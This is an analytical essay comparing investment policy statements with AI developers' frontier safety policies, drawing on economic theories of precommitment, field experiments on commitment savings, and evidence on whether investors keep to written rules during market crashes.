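# Investment policy statements as a model for precommitment in AI lab safety policies

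## What investment policy statements and AI safety policies contain

An investment policy statement (IPS) is a written document that sets a portfolio's objectives, limits, target allocation, decision rights and review procedure. Pension funds, university endowments and families with a financial adviser use them. A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published account of how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable documents.

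Pension trustees and AI companies both write these documents in calm conditions to control decisions they will make later under pressure. Trustees may have to decide in a falling market, and an AI company may have to decide when a new model is nearly ready to sell and testers have just found that it can help someone build a weapon. The question is whether a document written in calm conditions can govern such decisions.

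CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Institutional Investors* (2010) says that perhaps the most important use of an investment policy statement (IPS) is to offer a course of action for periods when "emotional or instinctive responses" might lead people astray. Anthropic (2023) similarly presented the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment that would create clear expectations and accountability from the start, though it expected the text to evolve. Both are attempts at precommitment, a step taken now that prevents, penalizes or exposes a later departure from a chosen course.

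### The parts of an investment policy statement

CFA Institute's *Elements of an Investment Policy Statement for Individual Investors* (2010) is a companion to the institutional guide. Both guides cover scope and purpose, governance, objectives and risk management, and give a sample clause for nearly every element. The clauses are fictional, and CFA Institute warns against templates because an IPS has to fit one investor's circumstances. Reading the sample clauses is still the quickest way to see how such a document works.

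An IPS begins by identifying the investor and the accounts it covers. The investor then sets an objective. In one of CFA Institute's samples, a foundation aims to earn at least 5% a year after inflation, measured over rolling 12-quarter periods. The limits on how the money is invested depend on what it is for. A sample college endowment expects to pay out up to 7% of its value each year, so it keeps at least 10% in assets that it can sell quickly without a significant loss. A sample pension trust may not borrow to invest.

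For private clients, the adviser must also find out how much loss the client can stand. CFA Institute illustrates this with a fictional couple, James and Jennifer Jensen. Their adviser interviews them and records that a loss of more than 33% in any 12 months would be intolerable. If losses exceed that limit, the adviser must act to limit further losses.

The document centres on the target allocation, the share of the portfolio that the investor assigns in advance to each type of asset, such as 60% shares and 40% bonds. The investor also sets a band around each target, a range within which nobody has to trade. Suppose the band for shares runs from 55% to 65% and a crash takes them down to 52% of the portfolio. Someone must now rebalance, which means buying what has fallen and selling what has risen to move the portfolio back towards its target allocation. CFA Institute's sample clause for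 institutions requires the chief investment officer to do this as soon as practical, and no later than two business days after the breach. The trade must bring the asset class back to within half the permitted distance of its target.

The sample for private clients leaves more to decide later. On the first business day of each quarter, the Jensens' adviser proposes trades. If the family's investment committee approves them, the adviser has two business days to make them. Trades under $50,000 wait indefinitely. The family therefore has to decide again every quarter, possibly during a crash, whereas the institution decides only once, when it adopts the policy.

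Rebalancing could conflict with the 33% clause for the Jensens. After a fall in share prices, rebalancing would have them buy shares, while the 33% clause requires their adviser to limit further losses, which probably means selling. CFA Institute offers the two clauses as separate illustrations, not as one policy, but an investor who adopted both would need a further clause to settle which takes precedence.

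Someone also has to check that the managers followed the policy. In the institutional samples, the investment officer reports the allocation by the third business day of each month and certifies that every asset class stayed within its band during the previous month. The custodian bank, which holds the assets, sends its own monthly report of the positions, so the trustees do not rely only on the manager's figures. CFA Institute also warns against switching between risk measures to highlight some risks or disguise others.

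The investor decides in advance how the IPS can change. In sample statements, an investment committee puts the IPS on the agenda of every quarterly meeting, and an adviser reviews it with clients at least once a year. CFA Institute suggests that the target allocation can go in an appendix, which the investor can revise without approving a new IPS.

Who writes and approves the IPS depends on whose money it is. In the sample pension fund, the retirement board creates and approves it. The chief investment officer and staff advise the board, identify when the IPS needs updating and monitor compliance. An investment committee of the trustees oversees the investing and may delegate the work to staff or outside managers. For a private client, the adviser coordinates updates and the client approves every version.

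An IPS places the tightest constraints on people who handle someone else's money. Each outside manager acknowledges in writing that it has received and accepts the IPS, and the manager's contract includes investment guidelines. Some advisers also owe the client a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and prudently on the client's behalf. Others need only recommend investments that suit the client. CFA Institute advises stating the applicable standard in the IPS because clients may not know the two differ. The owner has more freedom, since a board that approves an IPS can later replace it.

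### The parts of a frontier safety policy

While an investor starts from an objective, an AI company starts from threat models, which describe how a particular ability in a model could lead to a particular catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger this closely only if there is a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. The danger must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same damage with the tools of about 2021, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

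The company then sets capability thresholds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes these thresholds as levels of ability that would pose severe risk and call for new protections. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes OpenAI's two thresholds. A model with High capability could widen existing routes to severe harm, and a model with Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach Critical is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

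A threshold has no effect unless the company attaches a consequence to it, usually through an if-then commitment. This is a pledge that if a model has a stated capability, stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. Holden Karnofsky described the approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and METR had set out much the same logic in 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had the plainest corporate wording. It ruled out training or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe until protections had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

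OpenAI attaches different consequences to different thresholds:

- If a model reaches High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and against misuse before outsiders can use it.
- If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must also guard against the model itself misbehaving before the company uses it internally on a large scale.
- If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

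That last rule is unusual because it refers to safeguards that OpenAI had not yet written down in April 2025. The company was committing to stop and work out what they should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more loosely structured. It lists four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and AI that automates research. For each threshold, one entry describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. A separate entry describes measures Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should take, though it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

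The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide standard varies. For known kinds of weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet the industry-wide standard. For automated research, the industry-wide standard includes a strong argument that not even a top state-backed team could steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan is a set of projects, such as ambitious security research and comprehensive logging of its AI development, and it doesn't guarantee the level of safety they will reach.

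Since dropping its unconditional pause commitment in February 2026, Anthropic has firmly promised to delay in only two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It will delay if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It says it remains free to pause in other circumstances.

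Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that indicate a possible crossing. It can follow these tests with slower work, such as having experts try to misuse the model. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence. Anthropic has moved further away from fixed tests. It writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will be enough, so it asks developers for a persuasive argument instead of a checklist.

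The rest of a safety policy covers governance. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decisions, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors. All twelve companies in METR's comparison have provisions on accountability and on updating the policy, and eight have conditions for halting development.

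### The versions now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company's website still listed it as current on 2 December. It is the ninth version since September 2023 and the fifth in 2026. Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes and its reasons for them (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the changes are small, such as version 2.2's amendment to a footnote about which company insiders the security standard had to guard against.

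As of July, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* listed version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, as the newest version of the company's Frontier Safety Framework. The company calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains, according to an update to an earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). An outside summary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, says these levels trigger proportionate assessment and protection once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks.

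OpenAI's position is less settled. In the second version of its framework, dated 15 April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the text again before any model reached the Critical threshold. It had not yet done so on 18 August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a forthcoming model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity and that the company would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and it now judged them sufficient for release.

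On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page include no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May, but it explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

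### Which parts correspond

No published work appears to compare an IPS with a frontier safety policy at length, so the pairs in this table are inferences from the documents themselves.

| In an IPS | In a frontier safety policy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Acceptable risk | Loose: the investor can give a figure, while the AI companies mostly rely on judgement |
| Band | Capability threshold | Loose: both set off a required action, but a threshold has no target behind it |
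| Rebalancing trade | Required safeguard or delay | Close at OpenAI, loose at Anthropic since February 2026 |
| Investment committee | Board of directors | Loose: the committee oversees the managers, while the board mostly hears of decisions afterwards |
| Performance report | Risk Report | Close in purpose and timing, looser in who checks the contents |

The comparison is useful because both kinds of policy can specify a trigger, meaning an observable event, and the action it requires, which is a trade in one case and a safeguard in the other. Nobody then has to debate the response when the event occurs. OpenAI's thresholds have this form. Most of Anthropic's now have it only in part, because the strongest action beside each threshold is a recommendation to the industry. Even OpenAI's required action is less definite than a trade, since a chief investment officer can calculate how many shares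 to buy, whereas the Safety Advisory Group has to judge whether a set of safeguards makes the risk small enough.

The objective is harder to carry over. An investor can put numbers on both the return they want and the risk they will accept to get it. Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to outweigh their harms for the world at large, but gives no figure for either. OpenAI specifies how large a disaster must be for its framework to apply, but not what probability of one it will tolerate.

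A rebalancing band sets limits above and below a target allocation, and a trade brings the portfolio back within them. A capability threshold is a single limit, and a model that crosses it usually keeps the underlying ability, although safeguards can restrict what people get out of the model.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's RSP has required it to publish periodic Risk Reports on its models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering what the models can do, what protections are in place and how much risk remains. Each report must also disclose noteworthy departures from the practices in the previous one, which is similar to the investment officer certifying that every asset class stayed within its band. The pension trustees also get figures from a custodian bank, whereas Anthropic's own staff write the Risk Report. An outside review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit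 Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out so much that a public reader could not judge its conclusions. About once a year, an outside party also checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

An investment committee and Anthropic's board have more similar roles in approving a policy than in applying it. The board must approve any change to the RSP, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, much as a retirement board approves a new IPS. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions about particular models. The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

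## What precommitment is and what it costs

A retirement board can replace its IPS, and Anthropic's board can replace the RSP. Neither document physically stops anyone from departing from it, so whether it controls later decisions depends on what happens to people who do. Economists have a fairly well-developed theory of this, worked out mostly for savers and central banks.

To precommit is to change the consequences of backing out of a decision, which plans, forecasts, promises and public goals do weakly or not at all. Suppose the trustees of a pension fund intend to buy shares after the next fall in prices. This is a plan, and they can drop it without consequence. If they tell a colleague that they will probably buy, they are making a forecast about themselves. Assuring the fund's members that they will buy is a promise, and announcing that they aim to be back at 60% shares by the end of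 each year sets a public goal. Breaking the promise or missing the goal may embarrass them, but only if somebody notices and minds. To precommit, they could sign a contract that obliges an outside manager to buy within two days of shares falling below an agreed percentage of the fund, and require a recorded vote of the full board to stop the trade. They could still stop it, but doing so would be slow and visible.

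The line between a promise and a precommitment isn't sharp. Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter?*, compares a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who each say yes in church, in front of their relatives. The man and woman in the restaurant can later disagree about what anyone promised, but the couple in church can't, because a crowd heard them. Lohmann calls the penalty that such witnesses can impose an audience cost, and argues that a commitment constrains a government only if the audience is both able and willing to punish a breach. An AI company that publishes a safety policy makes a departure from it conspicuous, but the departure carries a penalty only if the people watching respond to it.

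Publicity alone may have little effect. In a laboratory version of monetary policy, Duffy and Heinemann (2018) found reputation "a poor substitute for commitment". Letting the central bank announce its intentions without being bound by them and making its policy more transparent each had at most a small or passing effect on welfare.

### Ulysses, savers and central banks

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), the first formal economic analysis of plans that a person will later want to abandon, opens with a passage from this story.

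Strotz imagines a man with a fixed stock of wealth who chooses the best way to spend it over the coming years. If he is free to reconsider later, he usually won't follow his plan, even when everything turns out as he expected. The weight he gives to a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, which Strotz writes as λ(t − τ), where t is the date of the pleasure and τ is today. As time passes, all the weights change. He will keep to the plan only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, meaning that he discounts every period at the same rate. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

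Precommitment guards against time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best when made is no longer the one the planner prefers when the time comes to act. Suppose a woman values any future payment at half its face value, however far off it is. Offered 200 pesos today or 300 in a month, she compares 200 with 150 and takes the money now. Offered 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven, she compares 100 with 150 and chooses to wait. Six months later, though only the date has changed, she faces the first choice again and takes the 200. Shefrin (2025) includes a version closer to investing, in which people plan which risks they will accept tomorrow and then change their minds as events unfold.

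Strotz saw two sensible responses. One is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for abandoning the plan. The other, which he called consistent planning, is to choose the best plan that one will actually follow. Under this second approach, an AI company that doubts it would halt a profitable model could publish a weaker policy that it expects to keep.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can face the same problem without any weakness of will. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But people can see that once enough houses are standing, the government will want to protect them, so they build. Other people's actions have changed which policy best serves the government's aims, even though the aims are the same.

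The best-known application is inflation. In a simplified version of the formula in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002), society's loss is half the square of inflation, minus χ times surprise inflation, because a surprise raises output. If χ is 4 and people expect no inflation and get none, the loss is 0. If they expect none and the central bank gives them 4%, the loss is 8 − 16 = −8, a gain that tempts the bank to inflate. But people can work this out, so they expect 4%, and unions and employers write it into wage contracts. The bank then does best to deliver 4%, because delivering zero would cause a slump with a loss of 16. The result is a loss of 8, with no surprise to raise output. If the bank could have bound itself to zero inflation, the loss would have been 0. As Lohmann points out, a benevolent dictator would have this problem just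 as an elected politician does.

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a different purpose for precommitment, which is to change what somebody else does. A negotiator who visibly gives up the power to make concessions can force the other side to make them, and a general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that his troops will fight. In these cases, the person being bound may have no weakness to overcome.

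All of this theory treats the bound party as a single actor. The social theorist Jon Elster, who had made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), later doubted that the idea applied to groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he argued that people who write constitutions are often trying to bind others, such as their political opponents or the next generation, rather than themselves. He also noted that a whole society, unlike an individual, has no outsiders it can ask to enforce its commitments.

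Both doubts apply here, though unevenly. Trustees who impose an IPS on a hired manager are binding someone else, and a court can enforce the contract. An AI company's leaders who write a safety policy are binding partly themselves and partly their successors and staff. Unlike a whole society, they can call on outsiders to enforce the policy, but they have to choose to give those outsiders some power.

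### Three reasons for abandoning a plan

People abandon plans because their judgement has become distorted, because their incentives have changed, or because they have learned something. Precommitment is a good remedy for distorted judgement and changed incentives, but it is a bad way to deal with new information.

When Ulysses hears the Sirens, he sincerely wants to be untied, just as an investor selling in a panic believes that selling is wise. In such cases the earlier judgement was better, and the person benefits from a rule that holds them to it.

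Even an institution with sound judgement may break a plan if the rewards for breaking it have grown since it made the plan. A central bank may surprise the public with inflation, for example, and a company that has spent a great deal on training a model may find its own conditions for release expensive to meet. Precommitment helps in such cases by removing those rewards, or by letting other people rely on the plan and act accordingly.

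The harder a commitment is to break, the more harm it can do when the facts change. Lohmann gives the example of France, which had tied the franc to the German mark. After German unification, Germany's central bank set interest rates to suit conditions at home, and France had to follow to keep the peg, even though those rates didn't suit its own economy. Lohmann thinks France might well have been justified in leaving, but French voters would have punished the government for a devaluation and were unlikely to listen to an explanation.

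Strotz left uncertainty out of most of his paper, but he used it to explain why people don't tie themselves down constantly, as his theory implied they should. He thought people are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will even pay to keep their options open. Governments hesitate to commit for a related reason. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe that a key reason policymakers hold back from stronger commitments is that deviating from them is more costly.

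The three reasons tend to occur together. A fall in share prices frightens trustees and is also evidence about the economy. When a competitor releases a powerful model, an AI company loses more by delaying, and the amount of harm its delay could prevent may also change. Anyone who wants to escape a rule will say they have learned something new, and may believe it. A clause that allows departures for good reasons therefore gives little protection, because people under pressure nearly always think their reasons are good.

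Precommitment also raises the question of why the earlier self should overrule the later one. Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", and that it isn't obvious which of them should be sovereign. His practical answer was to trust people's decisions about the future if none of the dates involved is close. He would let a man bind his spending for the rest of his life, as long as the arrangement began a couple of years later. By that standard, a company should write the rules for a dangerous model well before it has such a model to sell, and trustees should set their target allocation when they have no trade in mind.

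### Two experiments in the Philippines

Two field experiments on the island of Mindanao, both conducted through a rural bank called the Green Bank of Caraga, tested whether people will accept real restrictions on themselves and whether the restrictions work.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) studied a savings account that locked money away. Each client chose either a date or a target amount and could not withdraw anything until reaching it. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was the only financial difference. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Another group got the same sales visit and encouragement to set savings goals, but no offer of the account. This let the researchers separate the effect of the account from that of the visit.

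Of the 710 clients assigned to the offer, 202 (28%) opened an account. After a year, average bank savings among all 710, including those who turned the account down, had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) relative to the control group. That increase was 81% of what clients had held before the experiment.

The survey had included questions like the one about 200 and 300 pesos above. About 27% of respondents were impatient about the near choice and patient about the distant one. Women who answered this way were more likely to open the account, as the theory predicts. The effect for men was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

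The contract let clients withdraw their money early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but they had to produce a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's document. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A client with a target amount could also have got around the restriction by borrowing the shortfall from a friend for five minutes, withdrawing the whole balance and repaying the friend. The researchers found no evidence that anyone tried this.

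The clients may have saved more for reasons other than fighting temptation. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) note that a locked account also keeps money away from a spouse or from relatives who ask for help. Their own experiment was a clearer test of whether people use commitments to fight temptation, because it dealt with a habit that people wanted to break. Bank staff recruited 2,000 smokers in the street and offered 781 of them a contract. Smokers who accepted deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add more each week for six months. They then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned all the money to those who passed and gave it to charity if they failed.

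Only 83 of the smokers offered the contract, or 11%, signed it. Their average balance reached about 550 pesos, roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months. The main evidence comes from a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake or time to abstain for a few days beforehand. Smokers who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, an increase of more than a third. Between 9% and 15% of the control group passed, depending on how the researchers counted people who missed the test. A separate group received cards with graphic pictures of the damage smoking does, which had no detectable effect.

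Even so, 66% of the people who signed the contract failed to quit and lost their deposits. Those who failed had deposited an average of 277 pesos, compared with 1,080 for those who succeeded. By the halfway point, only about one in ten of those who failed was still making weekly deposits. Giné and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove larger deposits cause success, since more determined people may deposit more. But when people set their own penalty, those who most need a large stake may choose a small one.

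John, in *When Commitment Fails*, found much the same in another Philippine experiment, with 913 people. Clients designed their own plan of regular savings instalments and chose the penalty for missing them. Average savings rose substantially, but 55% of the clients defaulted and lost money. John suggests that the penalties they chose may have been too low to overcome their self-control problems. Innovations for Poverty Action's summary of the study, also titled *When Commitment Fails*, reports that 27% of those offered the instalment product took it up, while 42% accepted a different account that restricted withdrawals.

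In all three experiments, most people declined to be bound, with take-up between 11% and 42%. These were individuals deciding about their own small sums, and an institution may behave differently. But the results give some reason to expect that many companies, if they choose their own commitments, will make none or set penalties that are too weak.

### Commitment against flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how a person should restrict a future self who will be tempted but will also know more. In their model, a saver decides today which choices to leave open for tomorrow. Tomorrow the saver will learn how urgently they need money, represented by a number θ. From today's point of view, the right choice maximizes the benefit of saving plus θ times the benefit of spending. But tomorrow's self multiplies the benefit of saving by β, a number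 below 1, and so gives it too little weight.

Suppose θ will be either 0.8 or 1.2, and β is 0.6. A person with the small need will spend as though their need were 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, which is more than a person with the large need would spend on a calm assessment. Any allowance generous enough for a real emergency will therefore tempt the person who doesn't have one. If β is 0.9, the person with the small need acts as though it were about 0.89, well below 1.2, so the two are much easier to tell apart. Flexibility is therefore worth more when circumstances vary a lot and temptation is weak.

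Amador and colleagues found that the best restriction always includes a minimum level of saving. Above that minimum the saver may be free to choose, and under some conditions no other restriction is needed. The minimum helps because a tempted person with the greatest need would spend more than their earlier self would approve of in any circumstances, so allowing that much spending has no benefit. An IPS that lets a manager choose freely inside a band but not outside it has a similar structure, although people usually write such policies without doing the mathematics.

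The dilemma arises because only the saver knows how great the need is. If an outsider could verify it, the saver could sign a contract that released the money only in a real emergency. The Philippine savings account did roughly this when it required a hospital bill. Trade agreements do it on a larger scale. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes a system in which governments can set any tariff below an agreed cap, but can exceed the cap only by verifying the circumstances that justify it. Because verification takes resources, the system doesn't require it for every tariff.

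The requirement for verification is an escape clause, a provision that states when someone may set a rule aside. Susanne Lohmann proved in 1992 that a rule that can be overridden at a penalty can work better than either a rigid rule or complete freedom. In her model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. This keeps inflation low, but such a banker will do too little in a severe recession. The government therefore keeps the power to overrule the banker, but faces a political penalty for using it.

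When an economic shock is small, overruling the banker isn't worth the loss it would bring the government, so the banker acts independently and people can expect low inflation. When the shock is very large, the government would rather take that loss than accept the banker's policy. The banker knows this and gives way just far enough that the government no longer gains by intervening. The threat is enough to produce a flexible response in extreme cases, so in the model the government never overrules the banker and never takes the loss.

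Mihov and Sibert object that the result depends on implausible assumptions. The government has to choose exactly the right central banker and penalty for overruling one. People also have to believe that it will intervene in a crisis and at no other time. Real escape clauses are vaguer. British law allows the Treasury to instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could decide that a bad year before an election qualifies. Mihov and Sibert also cite other economists' complaint that if the government has to enforce the central bank's commitment, the problem has merely moved from the bank to the government.

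Their own proposal was a committee whose members serve overlapping terms. New members who would like to inflate hold back because they want a reputation for toughness later in their term, and they inflate only when a shock is large enough to outweigh this. The committee thus behaves somewhat like Lohmann's banker but needs no supervision.

Other economists model partial commitment as a matter of chance. In *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003), the authorities break their plan with a fixed probability that the public knows. *Loose Commitment in Medium-Scale Models* (2016) makes a similar assumption and defends it as a simplification that keeps large models manageable. A fixed probability is a poor fit for investment rules and safety policies, because the temptation to break a rule is probably greatest in the very situations it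 was written for.

Not all the evidence supports a trade-off. In Duffy and Heinemann's laboratory experiment, commitment limited the damage from supply shocks better than any of the discretionary arrangements, so the subjects lost nothing by being bound. But few real institutions can predict the conditions they will face as well as someone who designs an experiment can.

### A model of overrides

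A toy model with invented numbers shows how the penalty for overriding a rule should relate to the pressure on the decision maker. Let v be the true value of overriding the rule, and let c be the penalty the decision maker bears for doing so. Pressure adds a distortion b, so the decision maker perceives the value as v + b and overrides the rule whenever v + b is greater than c.

Suppose b is 5, and v is 10, 2, −3 and −8 in four different situations. The decision maker should override the rule only in the first two. Under pressure, the four values appear to be 15, 7, 2 and −3.

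| Cost of an override | Situations in which the decision maker overrides | Total value if the cost is a transfer | Total value if the cost is pure waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 2, −3 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10, 2, −3 | 9 | 6 |
| 5 | 10, 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Override forbidden | None | 0 | 0 |

With complete freedom the total is 10 + 2 − 3 = 9. If nobody may ever override the rule, the total is 0. With a cost of 5, the decision maker overrides the rule in the two good cases and follows it in the others, for a total of 12. The cost c then equals the pressure b, so the decision maker overrides the rule whenever v is above zero, as a person under no pressure would. A higher cost starts to block justified overrides, and a lower one allows unjustified ones.

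The third column assumes that somebody else gains what the decision maker loses, as when a fund manager pays a penalty into the fund. The last column assumes that nobody gains, as when an override requires months of pointless litigation. In that case, a decision maker facing a penalty of 5 still chooses correctly but incurs it twice, so the total drops from 12 to 2, which is much worse than having no penalty. A penalty of 1 is bad in a different way, because it changes no decisions and the decision maker incurs it three times. John's savers, who chose small penalties and then incurred them, may have been in roughly this position, although their bank presumably kept the money.

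People who design a rule should therefore look for costs that fall on the decision maker and do little damage to anyone else. Having to explain a departure publicly, under one's own name, puts little burden on anyone but the person explaining. By Lohmann's account, the Bundesbank worked partly in this way. From 1973 it announced a yearly target for the money supply, regularly missed it, and each time explained why to a small audience of bankers, economists and wage negotiators. This audience could tell a good excuse from a bad one, so the bank's reputation didn't suffer. In the terms of the model, the expert audience lowered the cost of an override when v was high. Voters could have imposed a much larger cost, but they couldn't have told good excuses from bad ones.

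An escape clause that requires proof can do even better than a wasteful penalty. Suppose an outsider can verify the situation worth 10, as a bank can read a hospital bill, and the rule allows an override only then. The total is 10. The rule loses the situation worth 2, but it avoids the mistake worth −3 and wastes nothing. It beats complete freedom as long as verification reduces the total by less than 1. So it makes sense to define the few most important exceptions carefully and be strict about the rest.

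The model's most doubtful assumption is that the pressure is known and constant. If b rises from 5 to 15 while c remains at 5, the decision maker overrides the rule in all four situations and the total falls to 1, the same as with no rule. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) discuss this danger when they ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public pledge backed by the threat of lost reputation might not be enough, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. A financial penalty that looks large today could look trivial if AI makes the country vastly richer. They add that the people in charge may change, or may want different things once they have more power.

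An AI company's safety policy has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The embarrassment of breaking a pledge may outweigh the profits from a modest model but fall far short of the profits from a very capable one. An investor's temptation is limited because a portfolio of a given size can gain or lose only so much. Patell and Guest distinguish raising the penalty for breaking a commitment from removing the option to break it, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. Removing the option avoids the problem of penalties becoming too small to deter, but it also rules out the override worth 10. A company unwilling to remove the option would need a penalty that grows with the value of the model it is tempted to release.

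## Whether written investment rules hold in a crash

An IPS is worth copying only if investors keep to their written rules in a crash, keeping to them improves results, and writing the document makes the difference. Some large investors kept to their rules in 2008 and 2009, and others did not. The evidence on results is mixed. There is hardly any evidence that the document itself is the cause, because investors who write an IPS may have been disciplined anyway.

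### How often investors panic

*When Do Investors Freak Out?* (Elkind, Kaminski and colleagues, 2021) examined 653,455 accounts belonging to 298,556 households at one of the largest US brokerages from January 2003 to December 2015. It counted a panic sale when a household's portfolio lost at least 90% of its value within a month and the household had sold at least half of its starting holdings.

By that measure, 9.0% of the households panicked at least once in 13 years, and four in five of those did so only once. In an ordinary month, about 0.1% of active households panicked. In October 2008, the month after Lehman Brothers collapsed and the worst in the data, 0.31% did.

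The true number could be higher, because the researchers sampled only accounts that were still active at the end of 2015, which leaves out people who sold everything and closed their accounts. It could also be lower, because someone who empties an account may be doing so for another reason, such as buying a house. A small, steady number of people emptied their accounts in calm months too, which suggests that many of these sales had nothing to do with panic.

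After 31% of the sales, the household had not returned to risky assets by the end of 2015, though some had sold only months before. In 58.5% of the cases where households did return, they did so in less than half a year.

Selling wasn't always a mistake. Elkind and colleagues estimate that someone who sold at the start of the financial crisis and stayed out for 15 months avoided a further loss of 17%. Anyone who stayed out for more than 34 months missed the recovery, and people who sold after the market hit bottom in March 2009 lost heavily by doing so. Deciding when to buy back therefore matters as much as deciding when to sell. Ang and Kjaer (2011), in *Investing for the Long Run*, recommend that investors never cut risk without also adopting formal rules for when to take it on again. A loss limit like the one in the Jensens' sample IPS would need such a clause.

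Investors who rated their own knowledge as excellent were about twice as common among the crisis-month sellers as in the whole sample. They may have held more shares or overrated their knowledge, but the finding is still some evidence against the idea that experts don't need a rule.

The best-known estimate of what bad timing costs investors comes from the fund research company Morningstar. In *Mind the Gap 2026*, Ptak (2026) calculated that the average dollar in US funds earned 8.7% a year over the ten years to December 2025, while the funds themselves returned 9.9%. The difference of 1.2 percentage points a year comes from when people moved their money in and out.

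This gap probably far overstates the cost of indiscipline, though many advisers use it as a measure of that cost. Fulkerson, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Timing Does Not Cost Investors 15% of Their Funds’ Returns*, reworked the previous year's edition, which had also reported a gap of 1.2 points, and put the cost of poor timing at 0.10 points a year. Riley (2026), in *Do Investors Really Lose 15% of Fund Returns to Bad Timing?*, explains that people who buy a fund after a good year will show a gap even if the purchase does them no harm.

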